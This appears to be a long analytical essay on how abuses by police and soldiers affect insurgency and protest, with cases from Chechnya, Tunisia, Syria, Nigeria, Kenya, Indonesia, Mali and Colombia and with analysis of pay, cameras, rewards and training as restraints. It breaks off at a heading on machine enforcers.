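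Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, tries to reconcile the two sets of findings. He argues that government violence provokes rebels until it becomes so extreme that they can no longer replace their losses, and that civilians then side with the government because doing so is safer, even if it kills more innocent people than the rebels do. His monthly data for Chechnya's districts cover everything from arrests to air strikes. One of his models predicts less than one rebel attack after a month without government violence, 18 after a month with 100 operations, and less than one again after 250.

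The average district had only 17 operations a month, so the Russians were usually on the rising part of the curve. Zhukov found a similar rise and fall in most of 71 other countries, but the turning point was usually far above the normal level of violence. Few months came near it, so the falling part of the curve is much less certain. Governments with more secret police agencies had lower turning points, perhaps because they knew better whom to arrest. This would fit Kalyvas's argument that selective violence frightens people more effectively.

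Zhukov's explanation does not fully account for Lyall's result. Lyall studied 159 strikes over more than five years, and few places can have suffered anything near Zhukov's extreme levels of violence from those strikes alone, yet attacks still fell. Shelling may work differently from arrests and raids, or a strike's effect may depend on how much other violence the Russians were using nearby.

### Private predation and ordered force

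None of these causal studies measures robbery or extortion. The deaths that Condra and Shapiro counted were collateral damage from fighting, and the bombs that Dell and Querubin studied fell where commanders sent them. These deaths did not depend on anyone's private motives, yet they reduced support for the government. Machine enforcers that killed the same people would presumably cause much the same loss of support.

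Lyall's data come closest to separating force used on orders from force used for private aims. Gunners at the Shali base were following doctrine, but a Russian commander complained of soldiers who "lob out a few shells, claim combat pay and get drunk again". Comparing the villages that each base hit might show whether the reason for the shelling mattered, but Lyall's main estimate combines these villages, and villagers may not have known which base had fired. The UNDP's category of "government action" is even broader. It covers the arrest of someone's brother whether the soldier acted on orders, out of a grudge or to get a bribe for his release. The rapes and false accusations in the RAND interviews often served private aims, but no one has estimated how many recruits they produced.

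Predation may win less obedience than force that commanders order, because villagers can hope that driving out insurgents will stop the shelling. If soldiers steal from everyone they meet, helping the army take control of the village could expose villagers to more theft. Even people who dislike the rebels then have a reason to keep the army away, especially where rebels run checkpoints more predictably than the state does. On the other hand, theft probably causes less hatred than killing. Researchers could test the effect of predation by counting civilians' tips to the army before and after a government starts paying its soldiers on time, in places where the fighting has not changed.

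### Mali in 2026

On 25 April 2026 the al-Qaeda-linked group JNIM and allied separatists launched attacks across Mali, seeking to overthrow its military government. Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2026) describes the response of the army and its allies, including the Russian-controlled Africa Corps. On 12 July soldiers shot dead five girls during an operation in the Ségou region. On 19 August an apparent army drone strike on a market in the village of Tombonkore killed six civilians and injured at least 20. Government forces also carried out reprisals against ethnic communities they accused of helping the insurgents.

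Three days later Human Rights Watch reported that another apparent drone strike, on 16 September, had killed eight civilians in the village of Guélédié. It also described beatings, electric shocks and waterboarding of detainees at an army base in Sévaré, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). An interrogator may torture on orders or for his own ends. Drone strikes can kill civilians when no soldier is close enough to rob them.

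The October findings are strong evidence of abuse but provide little evidence about recruitment. For the report of 19 October, Human Rights Watch interviewed 30 people remotely, including 16 witnesses, and checked videos and photographs. These interviews and images can establish what happened at a market, but not how many men joined JNIM afterwards. The abuses in the report cannot have caused JNIM's offensive, because it began in April and they date from July onwards, though earlier abuses may have helped JNIM find fighters for it.

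The reprisals against ethnic communities seem the most likely to create recruits, since a man gains little by staying neutral if soldiers suspect him because of his ethnic group. The 71 per cent figure in the UNDP's 2023 study combines Mali with seven other countries. To measure the effect in Mali, researchers would have to compare recruitment in places like Tombonkore with recruitment in similar villages the army had left alone. JNIM's own conduct would complicate the comparison, because civilians who fear the army may also fear JNIM.

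## Single abuses that set off mass uprisings

When American-led forces killed a civilian in Iraq, insurgents in the same district carried out, on average, a fraction of one extra attack. But this is only an average, and in rare cases a single abuse brings hundreds of thousands of people into the streets. The person who commits it is often a low-ranking official, such as a market inspector in Tunisia or the driver of a police vehicle in Indonesia.

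Four things seem to help a single abuse set off an uprising. People know the victim's name and can imagine themselves in his place. There is a record, perhaps a video or an autopsy, that the authorities cannot easily explain away. The abuse fits a grievance that many people already have. And people can see that others are angry too, which matters because most of those who hate the police stay home if they expect to protest alone. This list comes from famous cases, so it describes past uprisings better than it predicts new ones.

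### Tunisia, 2010

On 17 December 2010 a municipal inspector named Faida Hamdi confiscated goods from Mohamed Bouazizi, who sold fruit and vegetables from a cart in the town of Sidi Bouzid. He tried to complain at the governor's office, but nobody would see him. He then set himself on fire in the street outside, and died on 4 January 2011.

Tunisians also heard the claim by Bouazizi's family that Hamdi had slapped him. She denied it, and a court released her in April 2011 after his mother withdrew the complaint. Many reports called him an unemployed graduate, but he had never finished secondary school. Confiscating vendors' goods was part of Hamdi's job, so it was closer to an ordered act than a private one, but a slap would have been excess violence.

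A relative filmed the first protest and posted it on Facebook, and Al Jazeera broadcast the footage, so viewers saw other people's anger rather than the confiscation itself. President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali had Hamdi arrested, visited Bouazizi in hospital and promised jobs. But in early January police shot protesters dead in the towns of Kasserine and Thala, which gave the movement new victims. Ben Ali fled on 14 January after 23 years in power. Tunisia held free elections that October and remained a democracy until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021.

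### Syria, 2011

In early 2011, secret police in the southern Syrian city of Daraa detained and tortured a group of boys over anti-government graffiti on a school wall. Most accounts put their number at 15, and it is still uncertain which of them wrote any of it. The head of the local secret police branch, Atef Najib, was a cousin of President Bashar al-Assad. Syrians repeated a story that an official had told the boys' fathers to forget their sons and make new ones. No recording of the remark is known, and the story may have been embellished.

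On 18 March security forces fired on people demanding the boys' release and killed at least four. Syrian interrogators routinely tortured prisoners and were almost never punished, so the government at least tolerated the abuse of the boys. Assad freed the boys within days and dismissed the governor, but his forces also raided the mosque where protesters had gathered, and in April the army besieged the city. By then the killings mattered more to the protesters than the graffiti case. Civil war followed. The new authorities arrested Najib in January 2025, soon after Assad fell.

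### Nigeria, 2020

The Special Anti-Robbery Squad, or SARS, was a Nigerian police unit with a long record of torturing and killing suspects. Its officers also stopped young men with good phones or cars and extorted money from them. In early October 2020, a video spread that purportedly showed SARS officers shooting a young man in Delta State and driving off in his car. The police said that the officers were not from SARS and that the man had survived.

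The protesters may have been wrong about that video, but this hardly weakened their case, because many had encountered SARS themselves. The officers extorted people for their own ends. The government tolerated the abuse, since it had announced reforms of the unit several times since 2017 while offenders seldom faced trial.

The police dissolved SARS on 11 October and two days later announced a new tactical unit, which protesters saw as SARS under another name. On 20 October soldiers opened fire on a crowd at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos. The army first denied shooting anyone, and the number of dead is still in dispute. The protests broke up soon afterwards. Police extortion continued after SARS ended, as the roadblock order of December 2026 shows.

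### Kenya, 2025

Police arrested Albert Ojwang, a teacher and blogger, after their deputy chief, Eliud Lagat, complained of posts about himself. Ojwang died in a Nairobi police station in June 2025. Police said he had hit his head against the cell wall, but a post-mortem contradicted them, finding injuries to his head, neck and body that pointed to an assault.

Prosecutors told the High Court that Ojwang walked into the station alive and that officers beat him to death and tried to cover it up (Walter 2026, *OCS Talaam, co-accused deliberately assaulted Albert Ojwang to death*). They also allege interference with camera footage, according to Dawan Africa's *Albert Ojwang was assaulted to death in police custody*. Six people deny murder, including the station's former commander, Samson Talaam, and a constable.

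If Ojwang was assaulted over an officer's wounded pride, the assault served a private aim, but no court has established who wanted him hurt. Lagat stepped aside under public pressure, and the police oversight authority did not recommend charging him, as The Standard's *Police, civilians to face murder trial over fatal assault of teacher Ojwang* reports. President William Ruto called the death unacceptable, and a month later told police to shoot in the leg anyone who attacked businesses. Police killed dozens of people during the protests of June and July, and the government survived.

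It is hard to say how many of those protests were about Ojwang, because Kenyans were already preparing to mark 25 June, the anniversary of the day in 2024 when police shot people who had stormed parliament over a tax bill. But a judge cited the scale of the unrest after Ojwang's death when she refused bail to the six accused in September 2025 (Gitonga (2025), in *Court denies ex-OCS Talaam bail in Albert Ojwang murder case*).

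### Indonesia, 2025 and 2026

On 15 August 2025 President Prabowo Subianto announced a housing allowance and other perks for lawmakers equal to ten times Jakarta's monthly minimum wage, and protests followed. On the evening of 28 August a police armoured vehicle ran over Affan Kurniawan, a 21-year-old motorcycle taxi driver, and sped away (Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026)). He was reportedly crossing the street to deliver a food order while police dispersed protesters (The Jakarta Post's *Brimob officers appeal sanctions over ojol driver’s death* (2025)).

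It is less clear whether the driver meant to kill Affan. A fact-finding commission formed by Indonesian rights groups concluded that it was murder. Its witnesses said the vehicle stopped for about seven seconds, residents surrounded it, and it then accelerated over Affan (Nugroho, 2026, *Police brutality triggers August 2025 riots in Indonesia, report says*). If they are right, the driver must have known there were people around him, but he may have been trying to escape them. There is no sign that anybody ordered the killing.

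The police dismissed the commander who sat beside the driver and demoted the driver for seven years. By February 2026 neither had stood trial, while prosecutors were seeking two years in prison for four activists accused of inciting the protests (CNN Indonesia's *Activist charged with incitement questions justice for taxi driver killed by police* (2026)). Abuse that is disciplined but not tried falls somewhere between forbidden and tolerated. A court later acquitted the activists and criticised the police for excessive force (Amnesty International UK's *Acquittal of activists brings new hope for right to protest*).

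The commission counted protests in 49 cities on the day after Affan's death, twice as many as the day before, and in 76 by 30 August. Ravio Patra, one of its researchers, said that the killing, rather than social media posts, caused the riots, and that taxi drivers and ordinary citizens with no earlier reason to demonstrate joined out of anger. The timing supports him, but the protests had begun before the killing, and groups that wanted to clear the activists of blame had a reason to play down the posts.

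Prabowo withdrew the perks but also warned of "treason and terrorism". The Jakarta Post's *Crackdown on August unrest biggest state suppression since 1998* (2026) reports that he declined to set up an official inquiry into the riots, in which at least 13 people died. The Star's *Indonesia rights bodies find widespread abuses by security forces in 2025 protests* (2026) puts the death toll at 11 and reports that police detained more than 5,000 people, many of whom suffered beatings or electric shocks.

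The national police chief, Listyo Sigit Prabowo, apologised to Affan's family and kept his post for another year. On 1 October 2026 the president replaced him and made him presidential chief of staff (*Prabowo reshuffles cabinet, replaces police chief*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). By early November Listyo was under arrest. *Listyo's dramatic fall shakes security establishment* (Lai, 2026) suggests that his successor may be dismantling his influence in the force, which gives little reason to attribute his fall to Affan's death.

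New clashes broke out in Jakarta on 27 August 2026 and on the anniversary the next day. Two Indonesian rights groups blamed tear gas and the mass deployment of tactical vehicles for the escalation, which ended with the burning of public facilities (Dewanty, Muttya and Pangerang (2026), in *Rights groups allege procedural violations in handling August 27 demos*). On this account, the police again turned a protest into a riot, but through their handling of a whole crowd rather than through a single abuse.

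### When repression backfires

Researchers do not agree on what counts as backlash. Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2024) note that scholars generally use the word for an increase in the size, frequency, severity or violence of protest after repression, but that many use it more loosely. Bjork-James, in *When Does Lethal Repression Fail?*, follows a stricter definition, under which repression backfires only if popular or elite reactions make the government concede. All five cases meet the first definition. Tunisia clearly meets the second, and Kenya hardly does.

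*Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events* (Hess and Martin, 2006) argues that repression backfires only if an audience sees it as unjust and news of it reaches enough sympathetic people that the authorities have to take their outrage into account. The paper's best evidence comes from East Timor, which Indonesia occupied in 1975. On 12 November 1991, Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in Dili, the capital. Officials put the death toll at 19 and later at 50, while an independent investigation counted 271 dead and 250 missing. The British filmmaker Max Stahl had recorded the shooting and gave his tapes to somebody who left by another route, so customs officers found nothing when they searched Stahl in Australia. After the film appeared around the world, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands suspended aid to Indonesia.

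The same army had committed worse massacres in East Timor with little reaction abroad. Hess and Martin attribute this to the absence of cameras and Western witnesses. That is probably the main reason, but the Timorese resistance had also turned from guerrilla war towards peaceful protest in the towns in the late 1980s. By 1991, foreigners could no longer see the killings as part of a war between two armed sides.

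Hess and Martin also list five ways authorities try to contain outrage: they hide the event, disparage the victim, reinterpret what happened, hold official inquiries, and intimidate or bribe witnesses. Indonesia's government used several in 2025. It asked TikTok to suspend live streaming, spoke of treason, and detained thousands of people. The police held ethics hearings.

The list helps readers recognise such tactics but can't be used to predict when they will work. Hess and Martin expect most or all of the five tactics when repression backfires and at least one when it does not, so almost any combination fits either outcome. They chose their main cases because repression had backfired in them, and they present the theory as hypotheses to test.

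*Explaining political jiu-jitsu* (Sutton, Butcher and Svensson, 2014) examines what happened after governments around the world used extreme violence against unarmed protests between 1989 and 2011. Where a campaign already had an organisation, the violence was more likely to increase protest at home and cause defections from the security forces, but organisation made no difference to the reaction abroad. Among established campaigns, those with their own media, traditional or online, were more likely to gain support at home and to provoke a response from other countries.

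This fits one of Hess and Martin's cases, which began with an arrest that nobody reported as violent. In 1972 California authorities arrested John Richardson, a doctor who treated cancer patients with laetrile, an unproven substance from apricot kernels. Earlier arrests of laetrile doctors had caused no wide protest. Richardson belonged to the John Birch Society, a right-wing organisation, and its members took up his cause. By 1977 a committee founded to defend him had 30,000 members.

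Organisation may explain who can turn anger into a movement, but not why a bystander joins. He may have learned something, for example that the government is crueller than he thought or that the protests might succeed. Or he may be outraged by something that does not surprise him. In *Why Do People Join Backlash Protests?*, Aytaç, Schiumerini and Stokes (2018) tested these explanations with experiments in Turkey after the 2013 protests over Istanbul's Gezi Park. Emotion appeared to link police violence to willingness to protest. They caution that new information may matter less in democracies, where people already know a lot about their government, and in polarised countries, where few people are ready to change sides. New information might therefore have mattered more in Ben Ali's Tunisia. It is a separate question whether people would feel the same outrage if a machine had killed the victim.

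Bjork-James disputes the common claim that repression backfires only if protesters stay peaceful, using evidence from Bolivia between 1982 and 2021. Movements there that used forceful tactics short of armed violence also won concessions after the state had killed protesters. Indonesia in 2025 also fits the claim poorly, since Prabowo withdrew the perks after arson and looting in 42 cities.

### The abuses that set off nothing

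Hess and Martin call the absence of backfire "the usual scenario". *After the Massacre* (2006), however, examines 31 brutal repressions and finds that news of the massacre usually spread far enough, and enough leaders remained, for protest to resume. Its sample can't include massacres that governments successfully hid, which are the least likely to have led to protest. Sutton and colleagues found a related selection effect in a widely used database of protest campaigns. A list of large campaigns tends to omit those that violence ended before they could grow.

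The problem is far greater for single abuses. Suppose that enforcers commit 10,000 serious abuses a year and that one abuse sets off an uprising every ten years. The chance that any one abuse will set off an uprising is then 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that people film only 5 per cent of all abuses, but that every abuse that set off an uprising was filmed. The chance for a filmed abuse is twenty times higher, but still only 1 in 5,000. Anybody who studied only the uprisings would find a film every time and might conclude that filmed abuses usually set off uprisings.

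In March 2010, nine months before Bouazizi, another Tunisian street vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, burned himself to death in the coastal town of Monastir after a dispute with municipal officials. No national uprising followed, and the case is now mostly forgotten. Monastir was richer than Sidi Bouzid, which may explain the difference, but such explanations are easy to find afterwards. Likewise, Hess and Martin note that Los Angeles police had beaten many people more severely than they beat Rodney King in 1991, when George Holliday filmed them.

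Famous cases also make the first act look more important than it was. After a government falls, people look for the beginning and choose an event involving someone they can identify. If Hamdi had left Bouazizi alone that day, another incident might have started the same revolution a month later, or Ben Ali might have died in office, and there is no way to know which.

A better study would list every known police killing in several countries, record who the victim was and whether the killing was filmed, and only then look at what followed. The study by Sutton and colleagues comes closest, but it covers violence against people who were already protesting, so it cannot explain how the abuse of a lone vegetable seller set off a revolution.

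### Why rulers cannot see it coming

Aytaç and Stokes (2020) observe in *Why Protest?* that the Arab Spring surprised the autocrats it was aimed at. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model explains their surprise better than lack of effort does, since these autocrats had large secret police forces. In the model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a protest before he does.

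In a hypothetical town of ten people, each person will protest only if enough others already are. The number required is 1 for the first person, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10, so nobody will go first. Then a policeman kills a boy, and anger lowers everyone's threshold by one. The first person now goes out alone, the second joins him, and the rest follow in turn until all ten are in the street.

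A second town is identical except that one resident's threshold is 3 instead of 2. After the same killing, the first person goes out alone, but everybody else is waiting for at least two others, so he goes home. The two towns were equally quiet before the killing and equally angry after it. A ruler could tell them apart only by knowing the one threshold that differs, which the resident himself may not know. People who fear the police also have good reason to hide their opinions from anyone who asks.

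People's real thresholds for joining a protest depend on what they believe about others, which is why a funeral or a shared video can matter so much. Thresholds also shift for reasons unrelated to the abuse. If Affan had died in a month when nobody was talking about lawmakers' housing allowances, far fewer people would probably have marched.

The principal-agent problem makes matters worse because subordinates may hide an abuse from the ruler, telling him at first only that the prisoner hit his head on a wall. By the time he learns the truth, people are also reacting to how he has responded. If he gives way, they may conclude that protest works, but if his forces shoot, there will be new victims to mourn. Ben Ali and Assad each tried both responses within days.

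A ruler therefore cannot stay safe by restraining his enforcers only where an abuse looks dangerous, but he can lower the risk by reducing the total number of abuses. If there are 10,000 abuses a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off an uprising, the chance of an uprising in any year is almost 10 per cent, and halving the number of abuses would roughly halve that chance. This calculation assumes that abuses are independent of each other, but abuses that set off nothing at the time can make a later one more dangerous. In Nigeria, years of robbery by SARS had given people the grievance that made a single doubtful video believable.

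## What it costs to restrain enforcers

A ruler can try to reduce abuses by paying enforcers more, watching them more closely, punishing them, rewarding them for results or changing what they want. All of these cost him something, and some have made abuse worse.

### The honesty wage

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that an officer will refuse bribes if he is paid well enough to fear losing his job. A short calculation gives the wage he needs. Suppose he earns w, could earn v in another job, and can take a bribe of b in each pay period. If he takes it, there is a chance p that his superiors catch him, in which case he loses both the bribe and the job and earns v instead. Otherwise he ends up with w + b. Taking the bribe is therefore worth, on average,

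(1 − p)(w + b) + pv

He stays honest if w is at least as large as this, which means that

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p

The left side is the premium over his outside wage. If the bribe is 20 and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the premium has to be 180. If the chance is one in 50, it has to be 980.

Even in the cheaper case, the ruler pays a premium of 180 to prevent a bribe of 20, and he has to pay it to every officer, including those who would have been honest anyway. Better supervision may cost less. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.1 cuts the premium by 800, so a ruler determined to have honest officers should be willing to spend up to 800 per officer on that increase.

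The calculation treats each pay period as the officer's last. An officer with years ahead of him also risks his future premiums, so the ruler can hold back most of the money until the end of the officer's career, as a pension he forfeits if his superiors catch him misbehaving. At an interest rate of 5 per cent per period, an officer who expects a final premium of 180 needs only about 9 extra in each earlier period. But he has to believe that the government will still be there to pay him, and a South Sudanese soldier whose salary has lost almost all its value has little reason to believe that.

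The honesty wage also depends on superiors dismissing the officers they catch. If superiors take a share of the bribes instead, p is close to zero and no affordable wage will keep officers honest.

### Ghana doubles police pay

On 1 July 2010 Ghana's government doubled the salaries of its police, who had been its worst-paid public servants, partly to reduce bribery on the roads. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, examined the results using records from 2,147 truck trips between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, from 2006 to 2012. Drivers recorded how much they paid at each stop, what kind of official they paid, and how long the stop lasted. All the drivers had their papers in order, so they were not paying because of missing documents.

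Bribes might have changed during those years for other reasons, so Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared the police with Ghanaian customs officers on the same road, whose pay did not double, and with officials across the border in Burkina Faso.

After the pay rise, the police spent 19 per cent longer pressing for a bribe, relative to customs officers, and took about a quarter more at each stop, or roughly 25 US cents. They also let trucks go without paying at 19 per cent of stops, up from 10 per cent. But they stopped trucks more often, so the number of bribes per trip hardly changed. *Higher Salaries Can Worsen Corruption*, a World Bank blog post by one of the two researchers, reports that the total cost of bribes per trip rose significantly.

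Doubling police pay may not have caused the increase in the size of bribes, because police bribes may already have been rising faster than customs bribes. A comparison limited to July 2009 through December 2011, when this was less of a problem, gave similar results. Even if the increase only continued an older trend, the raise did not stop it.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think officers compare their income with what they believe they ought to earn, and that the pay rise raised this target by more than it raised their income. The idea came from an Accra taxi driver named Kofi, who told them the rise had made policemen "more important" people who needed the income of important people. Relatives may also have asked better-paid officers for more help. The truck data don't cover officers' expectations or families, so the main evidence for either explanation is that it fits the result.

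Superiors who take a share of the bribes might also have asked for more. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang point out that this should discourage bribery, since an officer who keeps less of each bribe has less reason to demand one. Their reasoning applies when superiors take a percentage of each bribe. If superiors demand a fixed sum, as they do at army roadblocks in eastern Congo, an officer may have to collect more to keep his post.

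IGC's *Can raising salaries reduce police corruption in Ghana?*, a summary from the research centre that funded the study, notes that enforcement did not increase along with pay. The honesty wage depends on enforcement. Suppose an officer earned 100, as he could elsewhere, and his pay doubled to 200. With a bribe of 20, the premium of 100 would keep him honest only if his superiors caught at least one bribe in six. Ghana's police probably faced a much lower risk, so it is not surprising that higher pay alone failed to reduce bribery. The honesty wage does not explain why bribes went up.

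### Cameras and courts

A ruler can try to raise the chance of detection by putting cameras on his enforcers. *Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) cites research from Brazil in which body cameras reduced police use of excessive force. It also cites a finding from India that police issued more traffic tickets after street lighting improved, perhaps because passers-by could now see an officer taking a bribe.

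Cameras do not always have this effect. In Washington, D.C., David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned which of more than 2,000 police officers wore cameras, and found no detectable difference in the use of force or in civilian complaints. Cameras may add little where bystanders already film the police and civilians can complain safely.

Body cameras may also add little restraint where nobody honest watches the recordings. In Kinshasa, station commanders set quotas for bringing in drivers. If those commanders had controlled the footage, they could have used it to check that their men were not keeping too much for themselves.

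Punishment requires courts as well as evidence. In February 2025, as M23 rebels advanced through eastern Congo, a military court in Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, began trying dozens of soldiers accused of rape, murder, looting and other crimes. M23 captured the city within a week. An army may need such trials most during a retreat, because its soldiers are robbing and raping the people they pass, but that is also when it has the least time to hear witnesses and the fewest men to spare.

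Few such crimes lead to a conviction. Military judges convicted 35 soldiers of rape or sexual slavery in 2025. That equals about 12 per cent of the cases that the UN verified and attributed to the army, but most cases never reach the UN. Services in eastern Congo registered roughly 90,000 cases in nine months. If the army was responsible for only one in 20 of them, it committed 4,500, and 35 convictions would be less than 1 per cent of that number. These percentages are rough, because some of the convicted men may have had several victims.

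Harsher sentences can only partly make up for a low chance of conviction. If one crime in a hundred leads to a 20-year sentence, the average punishment per crime is about ten weeks in prison. A soldier who expects to die at the front may disregard even that.

### Letting outsiders raise the alarm

A ruler who cannot watch his soldiers may benefit if their victims and enemies watch them. In *War is Governance*, Benvenisti and Cohen (2014) use this idea to explain why states accept laws that limit how they fight. They argue that governments and commanders wanted the modern laws of war mainly to control their own troops. Benvenisti and Cohen accept that the usual explanations, morality and fear of enemy retaliation, also play a part. A soldier thinking about surviving the next assault may burn a village that his president hopes to govern once there is peace.

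International law helps a ruler restrain his army because outsiders know the same rules. Civilians, neutral governments and the Red Cross can recognise and report violations, which Benvenisti and Cohen compare to setting off a fire alarm. The Red Cross normally reports in confidence to the side responsible before it tells anyone else. This suits a ruler who wants to correct his army without admitting that he has lost control of it.

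The ban on looting is a good example of a law of war that seems to have been written more for armies than for civilians. Armies once offered plunder as a reward, but it distracted men from fighting and led to quarrels over shares. In the nineteenth century, conscript armies no longer needed plunder to attract recruits, though they still needed to feed men and horses from the land they occupied. So the laws of war banned a soldier from taking a farmer's cow for himself but let his army requisition it in return for a receipt or, later, payment. A law written mainly for the farmer's benefit would probably have banned both.

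A treaty of 1868 banned exploding projectiles that weighed less than 400 grams, which infantrymen could fire from their rifles, but allowed the larger ones that artillery units fired. According to Benvenisti and Cohen, governments trusted artillery commanders to use exploding projectiles properly but did not trust ordinary soldiers to do so.

These laws also restrict the ruler, who gains only if the abuses they prevent would have harmed him more than giving up the restricted tactics does. In a civil war, he may not gain. Benvenisti and Cohen think that the government and its soldiers then often agree on crushing the rebels by any means, and that the government dismisses reports from civilians in rebel areas. They give this as one reason the law on civil wars remained undeveloped until the second half of the twentieth century. It also limits how far their theory applies to predation and excess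 violence by state forces, since much of it happens in civil wars.

Benvenisti and Cohen's evidence is mostly historical, and other motives could explain some of it. For example, powerful states pressed hardest for written laws of war, but they may simply have wanted rules that suited them. Benvenisti and Cohen also think armies are less interested in developing the law further now that technology lets them monitor their own soldiers. If they are right, a ruler whose drones record every shot will have less use for outsiders' reports and less reason to let the Red Cross in.

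### Rewards for kills in Colombia

A ruler can reward good results instead of punishing bad conduct. Colombia's government did this in its war against left-wing guerrillas, and soldiers murdered civilians to earn the rewards. They abducted people or lured them to remote places, killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas who had died in combat. Colombians call these deliberate killings "false positives".

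Such murders had happened before, but *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) links a steep increase to the policies of Álvaro Uribe, who became president in August 2002. Soldiers who reported kills could expect money, medals, promotion or leave. One soldier said a kill earned his unit 15 days of leave, and that men tried to earn it before important holidays. A secret army directive of November 2005 set out payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. In principle the money was for civilian informants, but soldiers received some of it. The directive did not limit how many rewards could be paid for low-ranking guerrillas, and units could produce the intelligence that justified a killing afterwards.

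Acemoglu and colleagues used records kept by a Jesuit organisation. The average municipality had 0.01 such incidents a year before 2003, 0.13 a year from 2003 to 2008, and less than 0.01 afterwards. The records list 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011. This is probably far too few, since the UN's human rights office estimated that up to 5,000 people were murdered under the reward policy.

Their model explains why the quality of the courts matters. In a simplified version, R is the reward for a reported kill, c is what a murder costs the soldiers in time and trouble, and α is the chance that investigators accept the victim as a guerrilla. Leaving conscience and punishment aside, murder pays when

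α × R > c

If c is 20 and the reward R is 100, investigators have to reject more than 80 per cent of false reports to make murder unprofitable. If the government raises R to 400, they have to reject more than 95 per cent. Higher rewards therefore require better investigators, but Colombia's were poor. Philip Alston, who investigated the killings for the UN, cited estimates that up to 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

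The pattern across 893 municipalities fits the model. While the rewards were in place, the murders increased more where judicial staff accounted for a larger share of complaints about public officials, a sign of weaker courts. They also increased more where colonels rather than generals commanded the brigades. Colonels had more to gain from a high body count, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. Deaths of real guerrillas did not increase more where the courts were weak, though they should have if the civilians had died by accident in heavier fighting.

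Acemoglu and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove cause and effect. They also calculate that replacing every colonel with a general would have reduced the recorded incidents by only about 6.5 per cent, and making every local court system as good as the best by only about 10 per cent. Most of the increase must have had causes common to the whole country. The rewards are the most likely cause, because the murders rose and fell with them, but national figures cannot rule out others.

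Colombia's government gained little from the rewards it paid. In areas with more colonels, attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not clearly decline, and the courts became worse. In the model, officers who profit from false reports gain from weakening the people who check them, which may explain the damage to the courts. After the press reported that the army had murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, the government ended the rewards and dismissed senior officers, and the murders almost stopped.

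Other governments have also made the mistake of rewarding their forces for killing. American commanders in Vietnam promoted officers for high body counts. Acemoglu and colleagues also quote a Philippine policeman who told Amnesty International that headquarters paid his unit for each drug suspect it killed and nothing for arrests. Software with a badly chosen goal could do similar harm even if no soldier wanted a reward.

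### Changing what enforcers want

Pay, punishment and rewards change what an enforcer gains from abuse, but not his private aims. Harris and colleagues tested whether training could change those aims. They randomly selected 21 of 32 police districts in Ghana's capital region, and about half of the traffic officers there attended two days of training in April and May 2019. The officers discussed why they had joined the police, described an ideal officer and adopted a shared identity as "Agents of Change". They received a certificate and a lapel pin at a later ceremony, but no reward for good conduct.

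About 20 months after the training, the researchers telephoned officers from all 32 districts and asked them to toss a coin four times and report the number of tails. Each reported tail earned 10 cedis, nearly an hour's pay. The researchers could not see the coin, but honest officers should report two tails on average, so a higher average reveals cheating. They found that the training had significantly reduced cheating, but found no clear effect on officers' willingness to report a colleague's misconduct.

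Whether the training changed what officers did on the road is less certain. The researchers had planned to send observers out in minibuses, as others had done in Kinshasa, but the pandemic prevented it, so they used police records from 17 districts. Officers in the trained districts filed more cases and secured more convictions, but the effect was concentrated in the first three months. Officers may have filed more cases because they took fewer bribes, or only because they worked harder.

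The effects of the training may have faded because nobody repeated it, or because superiors and colleagues resisted. Junior officers in the trained districts were less likely to win promotion than those elsewhere. If this was because they refused to take part in corruption, the two-day training was cheap for the police service but hurt the careers of officers who took it seriously.

Hoover Green (2016) argues in *The commander's dilemma* that rewards and punishments alone cannot control soldiers' violence. The title is a term, also used by Wood, for the difficulty of controlling people recruited to use violence. A commander who relies on punishment has to find out what his soldiers did when he wasn't there. Soldiers who share his aims need less watching. Hoover Green therefore expects armed groups with strong and consistent political education, which teaches fighters what the war is for,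 to commit fewer kinds of violence. These groups may still kill civilians, but be less likely to also rape and rob them.

She found preliminary support for this in a comparison of reported rape by rebels in different countries and in a study of armed groups in El Salvador's civil war (1980–1992). *Learning Restraint* (Hoover Green 2013) had made the same argument using detailed evidence from El Salvador. *Learning How Not to Fire a Gun* (Oppenheim and Weintraub 2011) likewise argues that political training reduces killings of civilians. The Red Cross (ICRC) report *The Roots of Restraint*, based on research on two state militaries and several other armed groups, reached a related conclusion, emphasising how soldiers come to accept rules as normal.

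The effect of political education is hard to separate from other causes of restraint. A movement with a strong ideology is more likely to teach it, but also more likely to attract committed recruits and to depend on civilians who share its beliefs. Cohen suggests that foreign sponsors may also have contributed to restraint in El Salvador. Like strict discipline, political education makes soldiers more likely to do what their commander wants, so it restrains them only if he wants restraint.

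Restraint may get soldiers killed. *How to Train Your Dragoon* (Ratner) presents the political scientist Andrew Bell's argument with the example of an enemy outpost beside a civilian house. An air strike destroys the outpost without risking any soldiers but may kill the family next door. A ground attack is safer for the family but more dangerous for the soldiers. Leaving the outpost alone protects both, but the enemy keeps it.

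Bell surveyed American officer cadets about weighing soldiers' lives against civilians'. First-year cadets tended to think it justified to kill a civilian to save a soldier. Final-year cadets at West Point, the army's full-time academy, mostly disagreed, and they were more willing to put their own unit at risk to protect civilians. Cadets who trained while attending civilian universities did not change their views on the killing. Ordinary students' views also stayed the same over four years, so age alone is unlikely to explain the change at West Point. The cadets may partly have learned which answer the army approves of, and a classroom survey cannot show what they would do under fire.

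## Which abuses machine enforcers remove and which return in another form

Training is meant to change what human enforcers want. A machine enforcer has no desire for money, sex or revenge to begin with, so if private aims cause most abuse, replacing soldiers with machines should prevent more of it than any wage or punishment could.

### A force without private aims

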